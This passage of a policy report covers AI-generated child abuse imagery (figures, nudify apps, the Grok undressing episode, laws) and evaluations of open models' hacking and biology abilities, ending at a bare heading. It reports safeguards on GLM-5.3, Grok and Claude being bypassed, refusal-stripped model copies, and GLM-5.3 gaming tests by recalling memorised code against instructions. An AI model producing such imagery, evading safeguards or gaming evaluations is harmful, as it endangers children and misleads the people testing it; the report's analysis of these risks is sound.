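The longest series of figures comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. Its *‘Worst nightmares’ come true as predators are able to make thousands* (2023) describes its first large study, in which analysts examined 11,108 AI images posted on one dark web forum in September 2023. They found that 2,978 broke UK law and that 2,562 of those were realistic enough for the law to treat them as photographs. A similar 30-day review in spring 2024 found 3,512 illegal images and videos, according to NBC News' *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online*.

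The later figures cover everything the analysts assessed, not just one forum. The 2024 figure for still images is the two-year total of 15,036 in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* minus the other published totals. The 2026 figure is from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

| Period | Where analysts looked | Still images | Videos |
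|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One dark web forum | 2,978 | no figure |
| 30 days in spring 2024 | One dark web forum | 3,512 including videos | |
| 2024 | All sources | 6,994 | 13 |
| 2025 | All sources | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | All sources | 6,310 | no figure |

There were 40% more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, as news reports stressed in October 2026. But 2025 was a low year for still images, with about a third fewer than 2024. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) points out that the new figure leaves out videos. The half-year count is still below the 2024 total, but if the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year will end at about 12,600 images, a clear record.

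The foundation's analysts believe that people who make this material moved from pictures to videos in 2025, when several open video models came out. This is their impression, because the foundation doesn't record it. The number of reports may be a better guide to the trend than the number of images, because one person can generate a large set of images in an afternoon. Reports containing realistic AI imagery rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025.

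The totals also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them. They can't go past paywalls or into encrypted spaces (Desmarais, 2026, *'Infinite violations'*), and they never see a picture that stays on its maker's computer. They label an item as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says so, or if its creator left information about how they made it. As the models improve, fewer images contain obvious mistakes, so analysts probably count some AI images as photographs.

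According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, AI-made pictures were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the foundation acted on in 2025. But about 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

The figures show that realistic AI videos of abuse went from almost unknown to common within a year, but they can't show how much material exists, how many people make it or how many children it depicts.

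### Local models and "nudify" services

None of these totals shows which images came from local models. The best evidence is what analysts have seen on offenders' forums, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) says that open models "remain the tool of choice" for making abuse imagery. Some forums ban members who use hosted models for it, for fear that the provider will keep records. These communities care a great deal about anonymity, though, so their habits may not be typical.

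Analysts have also found the adapted models themselves. Low-rank adaptation, a training method that needs little computing power and that artists use to teach a model a drawing style, can also teach it a person's face. One dark web forum offered 202 such models in December 2025, some of them made from images of known abuse victims. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Anyone who keeps such a model can make new images of a survivor years after the abuse ended.

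Fake nudes of schoolchildren usually seem to come from apps and websites. Someone who wants one picture of a classmate has little reason to install and learn an image model. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said they were victims of "nudify" apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or passed on the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram networks spread thousands of sexual deepfakes across more than 200 schools, universities and military units. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

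British children can report sexual images of themselves through the Report Remove service. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed the image was fake or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may come from ordinary editing software, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

A nudify website can run an open-weight model on its servers, so public weights may contribute to abuse through websites as well as on personal computers. But a website has an operator, a host and usually a way to take payments, all of which someone can find and put pressure on.

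### The Grok comparison

The largest known episode involved a hosted model. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

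These numbers aren't comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's. The campaign group counted pictures of people in underwear or revealing swimwear, many of which are legal, and it couldn't tell who had consented. Even so, Grok clearly produced sexualised images on a scale that nobody has observed from home computers. It was free, required no skill, and was built into a network that already contained the victims' photographs.

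But the company running a hosted model can also change it for all users at once. On 9 January 2026 X let only paying subscribers request images in replies, and on 14 January it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reporters soon found ways around the block. Regulators at least knew whom to investigate, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an inquiry on 12 January, followed by the European Commission two weeks later.

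Outsiders could also measure the problem, because Grok's output was public. They can't count the pictures that people make on home computers.

### Abuse images in the training data

Some early open image models, including Stable Diffusion, were trained on parts of a dataset that contained child abuse imagery. The dataset, LAION-5B, lists more than five billion links to web images, with captions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset linked to hundreds of known abuse images.

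The underlying study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods:

1. Cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file, identified exact copies of known abuse images.
2. Perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture, identified near-copies.
3. A nearest-neighbour search looked for other pictures in the dataset that resembled given images.
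4. Classifiers looked for abuse images that were not yet in any database.

The researchers found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. The researchers worked with child protection groups, which reported the original links to law enforcement. LAION, which made the dataset, withdrew it and an older one just before the study came out. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that LAION published a new version in 2024 with thousands of links removed.

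The suspected images were fewer than one in a million of the dataset's entries, so their effect on the finished models is unclear. According to Fortune (2023), researchers had previously assumed that image models produced abuse imagery by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless pictures of children. The discovery doesn't refute that explanation. If it is right, a model trained on both kinds of images will be able to produce abuse imagery even if its developer removes every abuse image from the training data.

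Cleaning the list was still worthwhile, because nobody should distribute links to such images and every later developer can use the cleaner version.

### Where other people can intervene

Nobody else can see the pictures being made on a user's own computer, so the opportunities to intervene come before and after, when the user downloads an adapted model, pays for something, posts a picture or contacts a child.

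Sites that share adapted models are the most promising place to prevent these images from being made. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Many were described as being for sexual images, though not all were for that purpose.

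In May 2025, the largest of these sites banned models of real people under pressure from its card processor, which stopped serving it anyway. The ban made such models harder for casual users to find. But within about two months, reporters found more than 5,000 of the removed models on another hosting site, where volunteers had uploaded copies. Pressure from payment companies also doesn't reach dark web forums, whose members often give models away.

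App stores can only affect hosted services, since a PC owner can install an image generator without one. They matter a great deal for those services because most people get apps through them. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that on 2 December 2026 the European Commission demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they stop apps for making non-consensual sexual images from spreading. The Commission included Meta as a platform on which such apps can spread. In 2025 members of the public told the Internet Watch Foundation that they had reached sites offering abusive chats and images of children by clicking advertisements on mainstream social media.

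Takedown requests work only after someone has posted an image, but they can still be the most useful help for a victim, because much of the harm comes from other people seeing the picture. Once a moderator has confirmed an image, platforms can hash it and block new uploads of it. However, a local model can produce a slightly different picture in seconds, and if the picture differs enough, its hash won't match.

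### How police find people who generate images at home

In the known prosecutions, police usually found suspects through their contact with other people. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making thousands of abuse images on his own computer using an open-weight model. They say he had sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported the account. That October a court in Bolton, England, sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, which he sold. An undercover officer had met him in a chat room.

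In February 2025 the European police agency Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against people who had obtained AI-made abuse images. The operation began with a Danish man who ran a website where users paid a small sum to see pictures he had generated. Police could identify customers through the site.

These cases suggest that police can catch people who sell or share such images. They provide little evidence about people who do neither, because offenders who go unnoticed never appear in court. Britain's National Crime Agency says police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of those cases involve AI.

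British officers can also look for abuse images at the border, where the Crime and Policing Act lets them require a traveller to unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that it holds such images. A scan then takes about 15 seconds to compare the files with the police's database of known images. In trials with volunteers, 70% of 44 scanned devices produced useful intelligence. The factsheet doesn't explain how officers chose whom to ask, so the figure doesn't apply to travellers in general.

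The scan detects only images already in the database, so someone carrying only newly generated images would pass. It may still catch people who use local models, because the models' makers often start from known abuse images and may keep them on the same device. If a traveller refuses without good reason to unlock a device, officers can seize it for a full examination, which may also find new images.

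### The laws in December 2026

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Adapting, possessing, supplying or offering an AI model optimised to make child abuse images; up to five years in prison | Became law on 29 April 2026 |
| UK, same act | Tools that generate intimate images; duty to remove such images within 48 hours | Became law on 29 April 2026 |
| US, Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones; duty to remove them within 48 hours | Criminal part since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
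| EU, AI Act | Systems that make child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | Ban applies since 2 December 2026 |
| EU, revised child sexual abuse directive | Would make it a crime to create or possess AI models designed for abuse imagery | Under negotiation in March 2026 |
| South Korea | Making, sharing, possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes | In force |

It was already illegal in the UK to make or possess abuse images, with or without AI. The new offence covers models adapted to make them, so police can charge someone who has such a model even if they find no images. It targets people who optimise a model for this purpose, not developers whose general-purpose models others misuse. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the date the act took effect, and by October news reports described the ban on such models as law.

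The British act also lets a minister authorise suitable organisations to possess illegal image generators for purposes such as testing. Testers might otherwise have to commit a crime, since finding out whether a model can produce abuse images can mean creating one. The act doesn't require companies to submit their models or publish results, which the Internet Watch Foundation considers a serious gap.

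The rules on intimate images of adults are stricter for publishers than for makers. According to Osborne Clarke, people who fail to comply with the British removal duty face personal criminal liability. The US act punishes publication with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. It doesn't punish someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and shows it to nobody. UK law has covered creating such an image since early 2026.

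#### The EU ban

The EU's rule treats providers, the companies that offer a system, differently from deployers, who use one, as Cooley explains. A provider may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such material, or if it can foreseeably and repeatedly do so without significant technical modification and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for this purpose. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

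Nudify apps clearly fall under this ban, and Grok as it worked in early January 2026 probably would have too, because undressing people with it was easy, repeatable and widely known. It is less clear how the ban applies to open-weight image models. If a model makes such images as released, its developer may be liable. If a user first has to add an adapted model from a forum, the answer depends largely on whether that counts as a "significant" modification. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

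The ban has little effect on a person at home, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Prosecuting them depends on national criminal law, and AI-made abuse imagery is not yet illegal in every EU country. The revised directive would require EU countries to criminalise it.

### Free expression and the "no victim" argument

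Some people argue that the state should not punish anyone for a wholly invented picture, because it has no victim. US law partly supports this argument. The Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may possess obscene material in their own homes, and in 2002 it struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography made without real children. In the Wisconsin case, a district judge relied on the 1969 ruling to dismiss the possession charge but let the charges of producing and sending the images stand. The government appealed. Federal law still treats an AI image of a real, identifiable child as child pornography.

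The most convincing reply is that many of these images do depict real children, because offenders train models on images of known victims or alter ordinary photographs. It makes little difference to those children whether a camera or a computer made the picture. Investigators can also waste time trying to rescue a child who doesn't exist.

Evidence about wholly invented images is weaker. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) argues that the images may lower inhibitions by making abuse seem normal, and that the anonymity of local models removes a practical obstacle. This is a reasonable inference from theories of sexual offending rather than an experimental finding. The Internet Watch Foundation also cites a Finnish group's survey of 5,171 people, in which 44% said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with children.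 The respondents chose to take part, and the survey was from 2021, before realistic AI images were available. It can't show that the material caused the thoughts, but it doesn't support the idea that such images are a harmless substitute.

Another objection to the Take It Down Act, from civil liberties groups, is that platforms may delete any picture someone complains about, including news photographs and legal pornography, because they must decide within 48 hours and risk a penalty only for leaving an image up. The act discourages some false complaints by requiring a signed request stating that the person pictured didn't consent, but it has no procedure for the person who posted the image to object. Supporters answer that a slower procedure would do little to help the victim, because a fake nude can reach a whole school in an afternoon.

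### Scanning private messages and devices

If images are made and kept at home, the obvious way to find them is to search people's computers. Critics object that this would treat everyone as a suspect, and that a government could later extend the search to other forbidden material.

The seriousness of the objection depends partly on the scanning method. The British border scan requires reasonable suspicion of a particular person and looks only for files in the police database. The officer gets an alert but doesn't see the traveller's other pictures. Matching against known images rarely flags an innocent family photograph, but it misses most new AI images.

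Finding new images requires a classifier, which makes more mistakes than matching known images does. Suppose a classifier checked a billion private pictures a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000. It would flag 100,000 innocent pictures a day, many of them showing people's own children, and somebody would have to look at them.

The EU has argued for years over a milder version, which lets messaging companies search their services for abuse material. The existing permission was due to expire on 3 April 2026. In March, legislators said any future measures should be proportionate, apply only to material already flagged as potentially abusive, and not open all encrypted conversations to surveillance. On 9 July the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on a new temporary permission. The Internet Watch Foundation argues that an encrypted messaging service could check a picture against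 known hashes before sending it, without reading the conversation. Critics reply that this still puts a scanner on every user's phone. Checking messages also wouldn't find pictures that their makers never send.

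## Cyberattack and biological risks from open language models

A gaming PC is enough to make abuse images, but the open language models that are best at hacking are far too large to run on one. To use them against a company, an attacker needs a rented or hijacked server, or a very expensive home machine.

### How far open models trail at hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that test skills such as finding flaws in software and breaking codes. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally require a specialist with ten years of experience.

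GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks the skill for the next step.

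The American testers at CAISI reached a similar result the same month. They judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, but clearly worse than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone has given it initial access. Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no defenders, a route to the goal that its designers built in, and no penalty for setting off alarms.

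### GLM-5.3

In April 2026 the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it was unclear whether open models would repeat it. By the end of August GLM-5.3 had come close on one kind of task. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company held back the weights for two weeks because of the result.

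Most of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' programs. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A grading program runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points for how much control it gains. The highest result is code execution, which lets the attacker run any program.

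Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on it in October, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. The table compares the Japanese institute's results with those of the British and American institutes.

| Model | Tester | Average score | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Japan | 21% | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 21% | – |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | 32% | 0 of 41 |
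| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan | 33% | at most 1 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | CAISI | 38% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan | 52% | 7 of 41 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | CAISI | 57% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, best of three attempts | about 61% | – |

In September Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits on its own. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*. If the attempts were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about ten, so the six extra successes don't show that Mythos Preview is better.

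Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about open releases, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points out. Jensen Huang, on the other side of the dispute, wants more open American models and runs Nvidia, which sells the processors for them. But Anthropic's interest can't explain the scores, because two government institutes measured similar ones. Z.ai itself published an average of about 8.7 points out of 16, slightly more than the 8.34 the Japanese institute found.

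Anthropic's comparison of safeguards should be read with more caution. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Other testers also met little resistance from open models. However, Amazon's researchers had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June, so Claude's perfect result depends on which techniques Anthropic tried.

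### Why the estimates differ

In October, Barry estimated that open models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, a longer lag than some other estimates. Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. A model trained heavily for one kind of task will score better on that task than on an average of many.

GLM-5.3 also did less well in longer attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the company had seen the same kind of progress in closed models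 starting with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

| Test | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Anthropic, complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Irregular, multi-stage attacks | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 or later | at most about 8 months |
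| Barry, cyber tasks | best open models | – | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates fit the pattern in general ability, where open models trail by less on short, well-defined tasks than on long ones.

ExploitBench gives partial credit, which makes its scores hard to interpret. Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving code execution once, and GLM-5.3 scored 52% but achieved it on only 17% of the tasks. The rest of the points were for intermediate stages, such as crashing the program or reading memory it should protect. An attacker may need code execution, the final stage, so the last column of the ExploitBench table is a better measure of danger than the average score.

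The number of attempts also matters. Anthropic's 50 successes in 410 attempts are a rate of about 12%. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker who tried three times would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.12)³ ≈ 32%

and one who tried ten times would succeed about 72% of the time. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so repeating an impossible one gains nothing. But CAISI counted the best of three attempts and the Japanese institute made only one, which probably explains some of the difference between their scores for GLM-5.3.

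A badly configured test can hide most of what a model can do. In the Japanese institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below its predecessor. The institute found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three settings so that the model received its earlier reasoning at each step and the software explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. With the same weights, the score rose to 8.34. The institute warns that a failed test doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because attackers can also change the settings until the model succeeds.

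CAISI tests American models without their system-level safeguards. This is the right way to judge how far open models trail, but it overstates the gap for a criminal, who would have to get past those safeguards to use the American models for an attack. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks it tried. For someone who phrases the request as ordinary technical work, a weaker model that always helps may be more useful than a stronger one that often refuses.

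Some scores may overstate the models' ability to find unknown flaws. Irregular also hid vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped. Comparing a program with the remembered version reveals a planted flaw, but it wouldn't reveal a real undiscovered one, because the remembered version would contain it too. GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code even when Irregular told it not to. ExploitBench has a related weakness, since its vulnerabilities are public and descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data.

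The Japanese institute also ran V8 without the barriers that Chrome puts around it, so an exploit that took over V8 there wouldn't necessarily reach the rest of a user's computer.

### What hardware these results need

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented H200, B200 and B300 data-centre processors. At the 8 bits per weight CAISI used, the model takes up 744 GB, which is more than five H200s can hold and over 23 times the memory of an RTX 5090.

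Renting this much memory, or paying a company that has it, isn't expensive. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other providers for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

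The Japanese institute estimated that running all 41 ExploitBench tasks with GLM-5.3 cost $679. Seven tasks ended in code execution, so the total cost was about $97 per success. All 41 tasks together took 74.5 hours, or about 1.8 hours each.

A home machine would be much slower. A 512 GB Mac Studio, at an estimated 16 tokens per second, would need about nine hours for an average task. A gaming PC that reads most of a heavily compressed GLM-5.3 from its disk, at about 1.1 tokens per second, would need more than five days. These rough figures assume that the institute's provider generated 80 tokens per second and that all the time went into generating text, and they ignore how slowly the Mac reads long prompts.

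But an attacker can rent a server that does the same job in an afternoon instead of five days. The Japanese institute also mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines, which spares them the rental fee. The slowness of home computers therefore does little to delay this risk, and limiting consumers' graphics cards would hardly reduce it.

Of the models that can run on home hardware, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash comes closest to being a serious hacking tool. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the blogger jyn (2026) puts the cost of hardware to run it at roughly $5,000 to $15,000. Anthropic says that Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026). About a week after Z.ai released the model, a copy with its refusals removed was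 already available. A criminal who runs the model at home leaves no records with a cloud company, which may matter more to them than speed.

### What an ordinary gaming PC adds

The British, American and Japanese institutes have not published results for open models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, which matter most for this question. Estimates of how much a gaming PC adds to the risk are therefore based mostly on inference.

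The low scores of Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B on command-line work suggest that small models would do badly at long attacks. Large open models also have more trouble as attacks get longer. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained tasks. GLM-5.2 abandoned a 32-step attack around step 11, so a model less than a twentieth of its size is unlikely to complete it.

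A small model can handle short tasks, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email or explaining a piece of code, and it can do so thousands of times without anyone noticing. This probably helps unskilled criminals more than expert ones. Testing a 27-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed on AISI's 18 easiest tasks would cost very little and show how much it helps.

### Biology

For biological weapons, the main worry is that a model could help someone without training do laboratory work that now requires an expert. Tests of knowledge alone can't show whether a model could do so, because the work also takes practical skill.

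The best direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices to do tasks related to steps in making a virus, working in a real laboratory with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

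Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with language models did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the data were consistent with anything from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into virologists, but it doesn't rule out moderate help, and it didn't test the stronger models of 2026.

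Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that someone would modify the model for harm and tried to do so first. Its researchers trained one version, with web browsing, to be as good as possible at biology tasks related to creating threats, and another to be as good as possible at hacking puzzles. The modified models still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. gpt-oss slightly increased what open models could do in biology.

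OpenAI had a reason to be satisfied with this result because it wanted to release the model, but the test was more realistic than one that leaves the safeguards in place. The comparison with o3 has since become less reassuring about open models in general, because by February 2026 the best open model, Kimi K2.5, had passed o3 on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

Newer biology tests of open models mostly measure refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models did. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't measure the model's ability in biology. GLM-5.2's general scientific knowledge is close to the frontier, though. It scored 91.4% on graduate-level questions, compared with 92.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. On harder scientific reasoning, the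 scores were 74.5% and 83.0%.

Slow hardware offers even less protection against biological misuse than against hacking, because a person who spends weeks in a laboratory can wait two hours for an answer. Small models run at home are limited by their poor memory for rare facts, but a user can partly make up for that by pasting in scientific papers. Lack of practical skill is still an obstacle, but Hong and colleagues tested only how well models in 2025 helped people overcome it.

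### The marginal-risk argument

A model that can help with an attack isn't necessarily dangerous to release, because the attacker may have had the same help already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as the risk an open model adds to what people could do with existing technology, such as a search engine or a closed model. To estimate it, they propose six steps:

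1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Measure how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences work against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the attack easier or more common.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a 2024 paper, found that most studies of misuse skipped several of the steps needed to assess the risk that open models add, usually the comparison with existing technology. It found little evidence that open models added much to the risk of automated hacking. Attackers already had software that searched for flaws, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix those flaws first.

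Parts of this argument still hold. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the flaws that models like Mythos were finding, often at lower cost. But that comparison is with skilled researchers, and a model that builds a working exploit for about $100 makes more difference to someone who couldn't otherwise have built one.

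How much an open model adds now depends largely on what it replaces. GLM-5.3 clearly adds a great deal over a search engine. It adds almost no ability over Claude Mythos Preview, but it has no list of approved users and nobody can withdraw it. For most criminals, the relevant alternative is a public hosted model, where each failed attempt to get around the safeguards risks exposing them.

Comparing each new model only with existing open models can hide a risk that builds up over time. OpenAI could say that gpt-oss added little to the open models of August 2025, and the next developer can say that its own model adds little to gpt-oss. Each release may be a small step, even if a series of them takes open models from harmless to dangerous. Testers therefore also need a fixed comparison, such as what a novice can do without AI.

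### Attacks and defence in 2026

On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

Before the end of the month, Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October" and a large theft from a cryptocurrency exchange. Disclosures aren't attacks, and they often mean that defenders found a flaw in time. Cryptocurrency companies also suffered large thefts long before capable AI existed. These events don't show that attackers used an open model, but they do show that the calm assessment from earlier in October was based on a very short period.

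The lack of documented attacks is also weaker evidence that attacks are rare for open models than for hosted ones. Anthropic could describe hacking campaigns that used Claude because it could see the activity on its own service. When an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, investigators see the damage but may never learn which model was involved. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy matters more to criminals than the highest possible ability. Saxe thinks no single task holds most criminals back, so they would gain from an agent that helps with many stages of an attack without a provider monitoring it. This prediction about criminals' behaviour is plausible, but the most concrete sign of it so far is the reports of open models on hijacked cloud machines.

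Defenders also benefit from these models. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, by the security company Semgrep, compares how well models find flaws in code. About 82% of the flaws GLM-5.3 reported were real, but it found only 14% of those present. Claude Opus 4.8 found about the same share with more false alarms, and it cost $1.04 per real flaw, compared with $0.15 for GLM-5.3. The older GLM-5.2 was slightly better than GLM-5.3 at finding flaws, so Z.ai's training seems to have improved the newer model's ability to build exploits more than its ability to find flaws. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, where the model's willingness to handle attack code was useful.

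Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how fast defenders can fix the vulnerabilities they find. A company has to install patches on every machine, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Defenders can use the months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. Those vulnerabilities still have to be fixed, however, and four to seven months is a short time for organisations that run old software.

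The Japanese institute suggests using tests of open models to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Security teams already rank vulnerabilities by severity, by whether attackers have exploited them and by how likely attackers are to exploit them soon. The institute would also consider whether a freely available model has built a working exploit. A company would move a patch up its list after checking which vulnerability the exploit actually used, whether the company runs the affected version and whether outsiders can reach that software. The institute hasn't yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

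A column in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to prepare, mainly by improving security, for a world where everyone has a model like Claude Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The tests of GLM-5.3 support the urgency, but not everyone can run a model of that kind yet. In late 2026 it still needs a data-centre server or a home machine costing thousands of dollars.

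## Where governments and companies can still intervene

Governments and companies can act before a developer publishes a model's weights, while websites distribute them, when someone obtains the processors to run them, and after someone has used the model to cause harm. They can prevent all use of a model only before publication. The later measures work better on models that need a data centre than on models that fit on a home computer.

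### Z.ai's staged release

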